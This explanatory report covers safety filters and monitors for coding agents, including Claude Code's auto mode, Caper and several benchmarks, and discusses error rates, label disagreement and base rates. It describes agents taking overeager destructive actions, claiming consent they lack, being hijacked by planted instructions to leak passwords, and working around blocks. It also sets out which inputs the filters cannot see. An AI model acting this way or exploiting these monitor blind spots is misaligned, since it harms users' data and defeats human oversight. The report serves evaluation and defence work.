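In the case from Anthropic's incident log, the user wrote "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete a group of branches on the server. Under the published rules, the filter should block the deletion. It reaches the third tier because it is a shell command that changes something. The first stage flags it because the request is vague and the command is destructive. In the second stage, the model finds that the deletion matches a block rule, since it would permanently remove shared work that the agent didn't create. No exception applies, and the request doesn't override the rule because the user mentioned branches without saying which ones or whether the server's copies were included.

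Suppose the user had instead written "delete old-header and test-2023 from the server", and the agent issues a command that deletes only those two. The first stage may still flag the command, because it is a deletion on a shared server and that stage is told to err towards blocking. In the second stage, the same block rule still applies, with no exception, but the user's message names the action and both targets, so the filter lets the command run without the user seeing the check.

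If the agent added a third branch to the command, the user's request would cover only part of the action. The filter should then block the whole command, and the agent could retry with only the two branches the user named.

The filter often gets this kind of case wrong. Ji and colleagues included 32 versions of the branch request in their test. The agent attempted 22 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 17 of them and blocked 2 of the 10 safe ones. The researchers deliberately put branches with similar names and different owners side by side, and they warn that their miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures from ordinary work.

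### What the filter reads

At launch, the filter received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed everything the agent wrote in its own words and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic left the agent's words out of the filter's input so that they couldn't sway the filter toward a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task might falsely claim, whether deliberately or by mistake, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a branch was certainly its own.

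Anthropic withholds tool results from its filter, as Google withholds page content from its filter in Chrome, to keep planted instructions away from the filter. Anthropic argues that the filter rarely needs this material. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do it. The filter can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked for the transfer. The agent does read the file, so the prompt-injection probe adds a warning for the agent if the contents look like an attack.

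Anthropic also tested the filter with other inputs. The filter performed worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's words and the tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision. When the filter received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions of any version. But it could not recognise consent without the user's messages, so it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

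The current version also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so a line such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the filter. A CLAUDE.md file can be part of the repository, so some text from the project can reach the filter. But the filter ignores auto-mode rules in the project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could come with rules that approve its own actions.

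### What the missing information costs

The filter often can't determine where the agent got a name. If the user asks the agent to delete "the merged branches", the agent first has to list them. The filter receives the deletion command with its branch names, but not the list, so it can't check whether those branches were merged or whether the agent made up a name. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

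A related problem arises when the agent hands work to a helper agent. The helper receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task the main agent assigns looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the filter at the handover, when the filter can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

Without the agent's reasoning, the filter also can't catch a harmful plan if the reasoning reveals it but the actions look harmless.

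The filter also can't see what a command does once it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the command `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project called the Makefile defines what "clean" removes, which might be a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. The filter can find the Makefile's contents among the tool calls if the agent wrote it in the same session, but if the file was already there, the filter has only the command to judge by.

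Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without an approval step. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the filter, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic ships it. But the small difference shows that a filter can do little when the harm is in code it never receives.

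An alternative called Caper first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It records which files changed and gives a reviewing model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in filter in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9%.

In Caper, a report of a command's observed effects mattered more than how much of the conversation the reviewing model could read. With the full conversation but no report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless actions that looked like harmful ones, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. Having the model predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but the model still blocked 61.8% of these harmless actions because its predictions were uncertain.

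Caper works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. If an agent tried to delete a branch on a shared server, Caper's report would show an attempt to connect, but the sandbox couldn't show who owned the branch or whether another copy existed.

### What happens after a denial

After a denial, the agent can continue the task. It receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the stated reason is just the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". In the branch case, the agent might delete only the local copies, or list the branches and ask the user which ones to remove.

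If the filter wrongly blocks an action, the user can confirm the action in the next message or open a list of recent denials and mark it for another attempt. Most false alarms require neither, because the agent usually finds another way. According to Anthropic, a false alarm typically leads to one retry.

When the user is present, auto mode pauses after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and it resumes once the user approves the next action. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty denials would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, but false alarms tend to come in groups. According to the documentation, repeated denials usually mean that the filter lacks some fact about the user's systems, such as which storage service the company owns, and will block every action that depends on it.

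Claude Code can also run without a user present, for example in an automated script. At launch, it ended such a run when the agent reached either limit. Now it refuses the action but lets the agent continue. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long job, but an agent that keeps attempting something harmful also gets more chances.

### The first published results

Besides the 10,000 real tool calls and the 52 overeager actions, Anthropic tested the filter on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. These included sending data to an outside website, pushing it to an untrusted repository and hiding a password in a web address.

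| | False-alarm rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the real calls were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 of them, and the second stage cleared all but about 40. The second stage also cleared some harmful actions. The miss rate for both stages together is:

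m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × r

Here m₁ is the miss rate of the first stage, and r is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases. For the overeager actions, 17% = 6.6% + 93.4% × r, so r is about 11%. For the data leaks, r is about 4%. By comparison, the second stage releases about 95% of the false alarms.

Auto mode is an improvement for someone who would otherwise run the agent without any checks. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reads every command carefully, and advises against replacing careful human review with it for critical systems.

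### Misjudging how far consent goes

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified a dangerous deletion, force-push or change to important infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one example, the user had told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review). That could mean anything from correcting the description to rewriting the history. The agent chose to force-push, and the filter treated the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the filter treated that single approval as covering later ones.

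These mistakes are hard to prevent because the filter has to accept consent given in ordinary language. If it ignored everything short of an exact command, it would block much of what users want, as the version that read only tool calls did. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

The second stage may be more prone to this mistake than the first, because a model that reasons at length about whether the user agreed has more chances to find something that resembles agreement. That would fit the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, but Anthropic hasn't published how many misses come from each stage.

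The current documentation says an approval counts only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push. "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers only one action, unless the user makes clear that it should continue to apply. These rules give the model a clearer standard, but the model still has to decide whether a particular sentence meets it.

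### Changes in August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, it described changes to the filter, including some that supply facts the filter previously lacked. Claude Code now checks the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and reports to the filter whether there is any to lose. The filter can then distinguish a harmless `git reset --hard` from an identical command that would erase a day's work. Because Claude Code runs this check itself, the filter doesn't have to rely on the agent's account or read arbitrary tool results.

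Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, the filter also checks whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted. A push that would be routine to the team's private repository can be a leak if it goes to a public one. New rules also separate secrets, such as passwords, from information that is only confidential. Confidential code is acceptable in a private repository, but the repository being private doesn't make it acceptable for passwords.

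The filter still can't always tell whether a repository is public. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, the filter can't read the output of a command that checks this. It treats a repository as private unless the server address, the name, or other evidence, such as the user's message, suggests otherwise.

The August version also has rules that no exception or user request can override, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning the transfer of code or secrets outside the user's environment. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The filter no longer has to decide whether the user consented to these actions, so it can't get that wrong, but it also blocks transfers that the user has clearly requested.

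Anthropic's defaults don't include hard denies for deletions or force-pushes, though organisations can add their own. So by default, whether the agent may delete a branch on the server still depends on how the filter interprets the user's request.

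## What counts as a harm when reviewers disagree?

Two reviewers can read the same request differently and so disagree about whether the filter made a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the filter stops it from deleting a branch on the server. One reviewer may count this as a harmful action stopped, another as a false alarm. A filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate therefore depend on whose labels the developer uses.

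*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how much reviewer disagreement affects test results. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction and one proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models then answered the same question. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the reference labels changed by up to 25.3 percentage points depending on which student supplied them. The ranking of the models changed much less, so disputed labels seem to affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

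Reviewers can disagree even when they agree on the facts. In one test from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator considered the extra details unauthorised, while an AI judge treated them as harmless context.

### Correcting for chance agreement

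The simplest measure of agreement is the share of actions to which two reviewers give the same label. This is misleading when most actions are harmless, because two reviewers who call nearly everything safe will usually agree, even if they never pick out the same harmful action. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

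Suppose two reviewers label 100 actions. Each calls 10 of them harmful, but they have only 2 of those in common.

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harmful | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 8 | 82 |

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 actions, each calls 10 of them harmful, and they agree on 84. By chance, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Expected chance agreement (pₑ) is therefore 82%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.11. If each had called half of the actions harmful and they still agreed on 84, pₑ would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

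In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether a customer-service agent had followed its written policy in 120 conversations. Between the first round of labelling and a later one, their agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.306. Both answered "compliant" more often in the later round, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 50% to about 63%.

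Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. For each action, it uses the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same label. With three reviewers, this share is 1 if they all agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if they give three different labels. The average over all actions replaces pₒ, and pₑ comes from how often each label occurs overall. Pochampally's students were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on 7, so their average agreement was 66%. Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure that also corrects for chance, was 0.44.

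Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate and one above 0.80 as almost perfect. These cut-offs are arbitrary.

### Turan's 125 actions

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured agreement on 125 actions of coding agents. The set, published in June 2026, is deliberately hard. It includes 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging environment, and 23 adversarial or disguised ones, such as a delete command encoded to look like random characters. Another 16 look alarming, but 12 of them are harmless.

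Three types of reviewer labelled the set: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with both (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

A gap this large can greatly change a filter's score. A filter that flagged exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic reviewer doesn't call safe would make no mistakes by that reviewer's labels. But the cautious reviewer's labels call for flagging 80 actions, so the same filter would miss at least 42 of them, a miss rate of more than 50%.

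All three reviewers were language models, however, and they disagreed partly because Turan had given them different attitudes to risk. The kappa of 0.52 therefore doesn't show how much real engineers would disagree, and Turan describes the simulated reviewers only as a stand-in for human annotators. Turan also set the reference labels alone, and the simulated reviewers' majority view matched 74% of them. Of the two Claude models Turan tested as filters on this set, one did slightly better, but the difference may be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

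People can also dispute a single research team's labels. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), the researchers labelled which pieces of information should be allowed to influence an agent's action. When outside annotators labelled the same items, their consensus matched 78.9% of the researchers' labels.

### Agreement among human annotators

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes MisActBench, a set of 2,264 steps by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Three people judged whether each step served the user's request and, if not, what kind of deviation it was. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts marked the harmful steps in longer workflows. Within each group, the reviewers agreed with one another much more closely than Turan's simulated reviewers did.

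| Source | Question | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Does this step serve the user's request? | 3 people | κ = 0.84 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Is this step harmful? | Expert panel | κ = 0.82 |
| Pochampally | Should the agent act without asking? | 3 people | α = 0.54 |
| Turan | How risky is this action? | 3 simulated reviewers | κ = 0.52 |
| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | Did the agent keep to the policy? | 2 people | κ = 0.31 |

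These values aren't strictly comparable, because kappa also depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. But people seem to agree less when they have to judge what the user or a policy would permit. Agreement on MisActBench may also be high partly because more than half of its misaligned steps follow a malicious instruction on the screen, which is easier to recognise than an action the agent wrongly assumed was permitted. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's goal. Many doubtful cases are labelled "aligned" under that rule, and a different rule could have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

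*OSGuard* also relies on human labels for 324 actions, but does not report how many annotators there were or how closely they agreed. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of a filter's apparent errors on this benchmark are really disagreements over labels.

People may also be more relaxed about unrequested actions than the usual definitions imply. Pochampally wrote 12 pairs of scenarios in which the agent proposes the same action, but the user asked for it in only one of the two. In one pair, for example, the agent moves a meeting after the user asked either for that or only to hear about calendar conflicts. Without the request, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The share of students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases the majority wanted the agent to go ahead. A filter that blocked every action the user hadn't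 asked for would raise many false alarms by these students' standards.

Some researchers remove disputed cases from their data. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped eight samples, four because the user's request was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. This makes sense if a case has no right answer, but it makes the test easier, and a filter in use still has to decide disputed cases. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) shows how much easier the test can become. Pairs of annotators labelled 160 agent runs safe or unsafe and agreed on 128. An AI judge matched 78% of all the individual labels, but 85% of the labels on those 128 runs.

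### Harms that nobody noticed

Even if reviewers always agreed, they couldn't label harmful actions that never reached them. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions include only those that somebody refused or flagged, so an agent's deletion of a file that nobody missed wouldn't be among them.

Counting only the harms people notice can make a filter look better than it is, because those harms are probably also easier for a filter to recognise. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions and people notice 60. The filter catches 50 of those 60, so its measured miss rate is 17%. If it catches only 10 of the other 40, its true miss rate is 40%. Unnoticed harms can also inflate the measured false-alarm rate. If the developer assumes that a sample of ordinary traffic is harmless, each harmful action in it that the filter correctly flags counts as a false alarm.

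Researchers can fill some of the gap with artificial examples. Ning and colleagues found only 158 misaligned actions that arose without an attack in the runs they collected from existing benchmarks, and about one in six of those was harmful. So they had a language model pick one of 13 types of mistake, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions, and find a point in a normal run where an agent might plausibly make it. In one example, the user asks for a video's subtitles as a separate file. The agent extracts them, then deletes the original video while tidying up. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed list of mistakes can't cover every way an agent might fail.

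Labels also depend on what the annotators can see. Ning and colleagues showed their annotators the screen before and after each action, so they could recognise some harms that a filter would have to predict. OSGuard's annotators received only what the filter receives. Their labels are a fairer test of the filter's judgment but may leave out harms that become visible only after the action. Neither method would catch damage that appears a week later.

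### When approvals become training data

A reviewer who sees a harmful action may still approve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such approvals could make later systems worse. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how rarely users object. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts this as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve without much thought. Reviewers then check even less carefully, which makes the next round of training data worse.

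Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. Their August 2026 position paper doesn't measure the loop in any deployed system. There is evidence for some parts of it, including that users prefer models that agree with them, but the complete loop is still only a hypothesis.

The argument is about training agents, but a filter could have a similar problem if its developer treated approvals as proof of safety. Suppose agents ask users to approve 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and users approve 93% overall, including 60 of the harmful ones. The filter would then learn from 60 harmful examples labeled "safe", which are a tiny share of the approvals but more than half of the harmful actions. Refusals would also be poor evidence of harm, since only 40 of the 7,000 refused actions would be harmful. Users can refuse an action simply because they have changed their minds.

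Mitchell and colleagues say developers should check approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people are reviewing. One way is to plant known errors among the agent's outputs and see whether the reviewer catches them. A developer could then leave out approvals from periods when the reviewer missed the planted errors. The researchers caution that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff.

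### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to have several people label each action and use the majority label. This removes careless mistakes, but it can also hide real disagreement. In Pochampally's data, one of the three students disagreed with the majority on 70 of the 149 labels. Three labellers also need three times as many hours as one, and people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same harms.

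A developer can keep every label instead of only the majority label. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, did this with fifteen annotators, who played shoppers and decided whether an agent could buy a product without asking. The annotators disagreed with each other, but each was fairly consistent. After 30 to 40 labels from one person, a simple model could predict that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79. A filter could therefore learn which actions a particular user would allow without being asked, but what the model learned about buying clothes didn't carry over to booking hotels, or vice versa.

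Grading severity lets a developer count a wiped database as worse than a lost temporary file. Turan gives a wrongly allowed action a penalty of 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked, compared with 1 for stopping a safe action. Turan chose these penalties, and a smaller gap between them would change the best threshold. Grading doesn't always make disagreements smaller. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators rated the risk of tool calls from 0 to 3 and gave identical scores 91.5% of the time. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised this only to 91.7%, so when annotators disagreed, they nearly always disagreed by at least two points.

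Separate scores for severity and authorisation would show which of the two reviewers disagree about. Deleting a live database at the owner's request is severe but authorised, while renaming a colleague's draft without asking is minor but unauthorised. A single "harmful" label mixes the two. Reviewers may agree more easily on factual questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three annotators classified 538 tools by the data they handle and whether they reach outside systems, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. But they worked only from the tools' descriptions and didn't judge whether any particular use was justified. The two scores are also hard to separate in practice. Pochampally tried to vary only the stakes or the reversibility of an action in 24 pairs of scenarios, but a later check found that 13 pairs had changed something else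 too. Somebody must still decide how to combine the scores, because the filter has to either allow the action or stop it.

An organisation can also write down what it permits. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 75 items against legal and regulatory criteria and disagreed on many of them. When they relabelled 35 of the contested items using explicit conditions for when each rule applies, agreement (kappa) between the three pairs of annotators was 0.73, 0.74 and 0.91. Models benefit from clear rules too. Pochampally tested three models with written policies, and each decided correctly at least 97% of the time, averaging its accuracy on cases where the agent should act and cases where it should ask.

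But a written policy doesn't guarantee agreement, since the two annotators with a kappa of 0.31 were reading the same policy document. A policy can also make reviewers consistent without making them right. If it lets agents delete any branch older than a year, reviewers can all agree that a deletion is allowed even when the branch holds the only copy of somebody's work. And a filter's error rates under one organisation's policy may not apply to another organisation that defines harm differently.

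## How is a reduction in harmful errors measured?

The most direct measure compares how many harmful actions agents complete with and without the filter on the same work. Developers rarely publish this comparison. They usually run the filter on a fixed set of recorded actions and report its miss rate and false-alarm rate. How much harm the filter prevents also depends on how common harmful actions are and what the agent does after a block.

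### Absolute and relative reduction

Let N be the number of actions, b the base rate and R the filter's recall. Let a be the share of blocked harmful actions whose harm happens anyway, because the agent reaches the same result by another route. If the filter changes nothing else about the agent's behaviour, then:

Harm without the filter = N × b

Harm with the filter = N × b × [1 − R(1 − a)]

Absolute reduction, per action = b × R × (1 − a)

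Relative reduction = R × (1 − a)

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 83 of them, a recall of 83%. If every block prevents the harm, 17 harmful actions still go through, so the relative reduction is 83%. If the agent gets around a quarter of the blocks, about 38 harmful actions go through and the relative reduction falls to 62%. If harmful actions were a tenth as common, the relative reduction would stay the same, but the filter would prevent only a tenth as much harm.

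A large relative reduction can therefore be a small absolute one. Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, a relative reduction of 100%. But Anthropic reports that the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% without a filter, so the absolute reduction was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

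Wu and colleagues measured completed harm directly. They used their own tasks with hidden harms and 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which a legitimate programming request can lead to harm such as a leaked password.

| Tasks and filter | Harm without approval | Harm with the filter | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER, auto mode | 19.7% | 14.8% | 4.9 points | 25% |
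| SABER, Caper | 19.7% | 6.7% | 13.0 points | 66% |
| Hidden harms, auto mode | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.9 points | 12% |
| Hidden harms, Caper | 71.6% | 7.8% | 63.8 points | 89% |

Auto mode's relative reduction in harm was larger on SABER, but its absolute reduction was larger on the hidden harms, because harm was much more common there. On SABER, it prevented one harmful outcome for about every 20 tasks. Auto mode ran inside Claude Code and Caper ran in the researchers' own software, so the surrounding program may explain some of the differences between them. When Wu and colleagues ran Caper inside Claude Code, the harm rate on SABER was 10.0%.

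Harm can also fall because the agent gets less done, so a reduction in harm is hard to judge without also measuring how much the agent completes. Without approval, the agent safely completed 57.4% of the SABER tasks, compared with 48.6% under Caper and 44.0% under auto mode. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both safety and usefulness for its filter, which had a safety rate of 72.92% in a live test and preserved 90.38% of the agent's usefulness.

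A safeguard can increase harm. On the hidden-harm tasks, 94.1% of runs ended in harm with a guardrail model called TS-Guard, compared with 71.6% without approval. Another system, YoloFS, lets each command run and then shows the agent what changed so that it can undo mistakes. On SABER, its harm rate was 21.2%, slightly above the 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked credentials, which the agent can't take back once it has sent them.

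In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four agents with and without a filter that predicts the consequences of each action. On office-style digital tasks, all four followed the safety rules better with the filter. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that succeeded and were confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for one agent and fell for the other three.

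The researchers also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. An agent may behave more cautiously simply because it is interrupted. To show that the filter's judgment caused an improvement, a developer could add a third condition in which the filter blocks actions just as often but at random.

### Why most flags can be false

If F is the false-alarm rate, the base rate affects precision as follows:

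Precision = bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

The next table applies this formula to the published figures for Claude Code's filter at launch, 83% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The base rates are assumed because Anthropic's account doesn't include one.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful actions in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
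| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 8 | about 2 | 400 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. When harm is this rare, better recall would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, even a filter that caught every harmful action would be right in only 2.4% of its flags. With its current recall, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,000 harmless actions, to be right half the time.

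The highest of these base rates, one harmful call in 100, is probably too high for ordinary coding. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, so the filter flagged about 40 of them. If 100 of those calls had been harmful, a filter with 83% recall would have flagged about 83 harmful calls. This reasoning holds unless Anthropic removed harmful calls from the sample first.

Low precision matters less when a false alarm makes the agent retry once than when the filter sends every flag to a person.

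Harmful examples usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. In test sets that included both normal and harmful or abnormal examples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share.

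*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for its detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the test runs had failed, a rate the paper calls unrealistic. The main threshold allows false alarms on 10% of successful runs. If only one run in 100 failed, about 9% of the detector's flags at that threshold would be correct, even if it caught every failure.

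Researchers can correct for this by calculating precision at a stated base rate, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does, but the result depends on the rate they choose. *StepShield* (2026) tests a language model that judges whether an agent has gone rogue. The model had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate. At the test set's rogue rate of 8.1%, which *StepShield* describes as realistic, about 60% of the model's alerts would be right. At a rogue rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% would be right.

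### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a review of 610 agent sessions from its internal data that were flagged by a detector it is building into a product. The detector reads whole sessions and looks mainly for people using agents to attack or misuse computer systems, not for agents that overstep on their own.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
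| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Of the flags, 3.4% were confirmed detections. If all 28 unresolved sessions were also real detections, the figure would be 8%. Most of the remaining flags came from legitimate tasks that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence poorly predicted which flags were real.

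The result resembles the lower rows of the base-rate table, but we can't infer Snowflake's base rate from it. The detector selected all 610 sessions in the review, so the review doesn't cover any that the detector missed. Snowflake also says the figures don't represent accuracy in production. This is Snowflake's account of its own product, and nobody outside the company has checked the labels.

In a separate trial, Snowflake ran its detector on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. This one-in-three result isn't directly comparable with 21 in 610 because it counts people instead of sessions, and three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Three other models also reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector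 had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This kind of review can find cases the detector missed, but Snowflake doesn't report how many it found.

The type of harmless work also affects precision. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% with the rest all plainly harmless and 3.9% with the rest all harmless but suspicious-looking. A company with many security engineers, whose harmless work may look suspicious, could therefore get several times as many false alarms as another company using the same detector.

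### How certain the figures are

Anthropic's 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 overeager actions. A different 52 actions could easily have produced 6 misses or 13. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so the filter's recall on such actions could plausibly be between 70% and 91%.

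The first stage's published miss rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses in 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Averaging several runs could produce such a figure, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The false-alarm rate is estimated from far more data. For 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats each call as independent and false alarms tend to come in groups.

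At an assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 11% using the worst ends of the two intervals and about 24% using the best ends. Changing the assumed base rate tenfold has a much bigger effect, raising precision to 68% at 1 in 100 or lowering it to 2% at 1 in 10,000.

A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. *Parallax* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0% because its filter blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The true rate could be as high as 6%, using the rough rule of 3/n for zero events in n trials. That is fifteen times the rate Anthropic reports. In its strictest configuration, the same system blocked 18 of the 50 actions.

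Repeating a test provides less evidence than testing new cases. The Trajectory Labs test ran 72 attacks ten times each against every model, and counting all 720 attempts gives an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.4%. But if an attack nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds against a given model, ten repetitions provide little more evidence than one. Counting only the 72 different attacks raises the upper limit to about 4%.

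Differences between filters should also be reported with confidence intervals. Auto mode's reduction of 4.9 points on SABER has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points, if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The benefit on these tasks is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### The curve of misses against false alarms

Plotting a filter's miss rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold shows how many extra false alarms come with each reduction in misses. The usual version, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots recall (one minus the miss rate) instead, which flips the curve vertically. It starts at a threshold so high that the filter flags nothing and ends at one so low that it flags everything.

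The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarises the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the curve plots the miss rate instead of recall, a smaller area is better.

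The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing how well filters rank actions. But it covers the whole range of false-alarm rates, including settings at which a filter would flag half of all harmless actions. When harm is rare, only the part of the curve with a very low false-alarm rate is usable.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. They ran it with two models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo.

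| Model behind the monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The two versions have almost identical areas under the curve, but the second version's alerts would be right more than three times as often because its yes-or-no decisions correspond to a different point on the curve. The 32% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because the test had only 392 harmless sessions.

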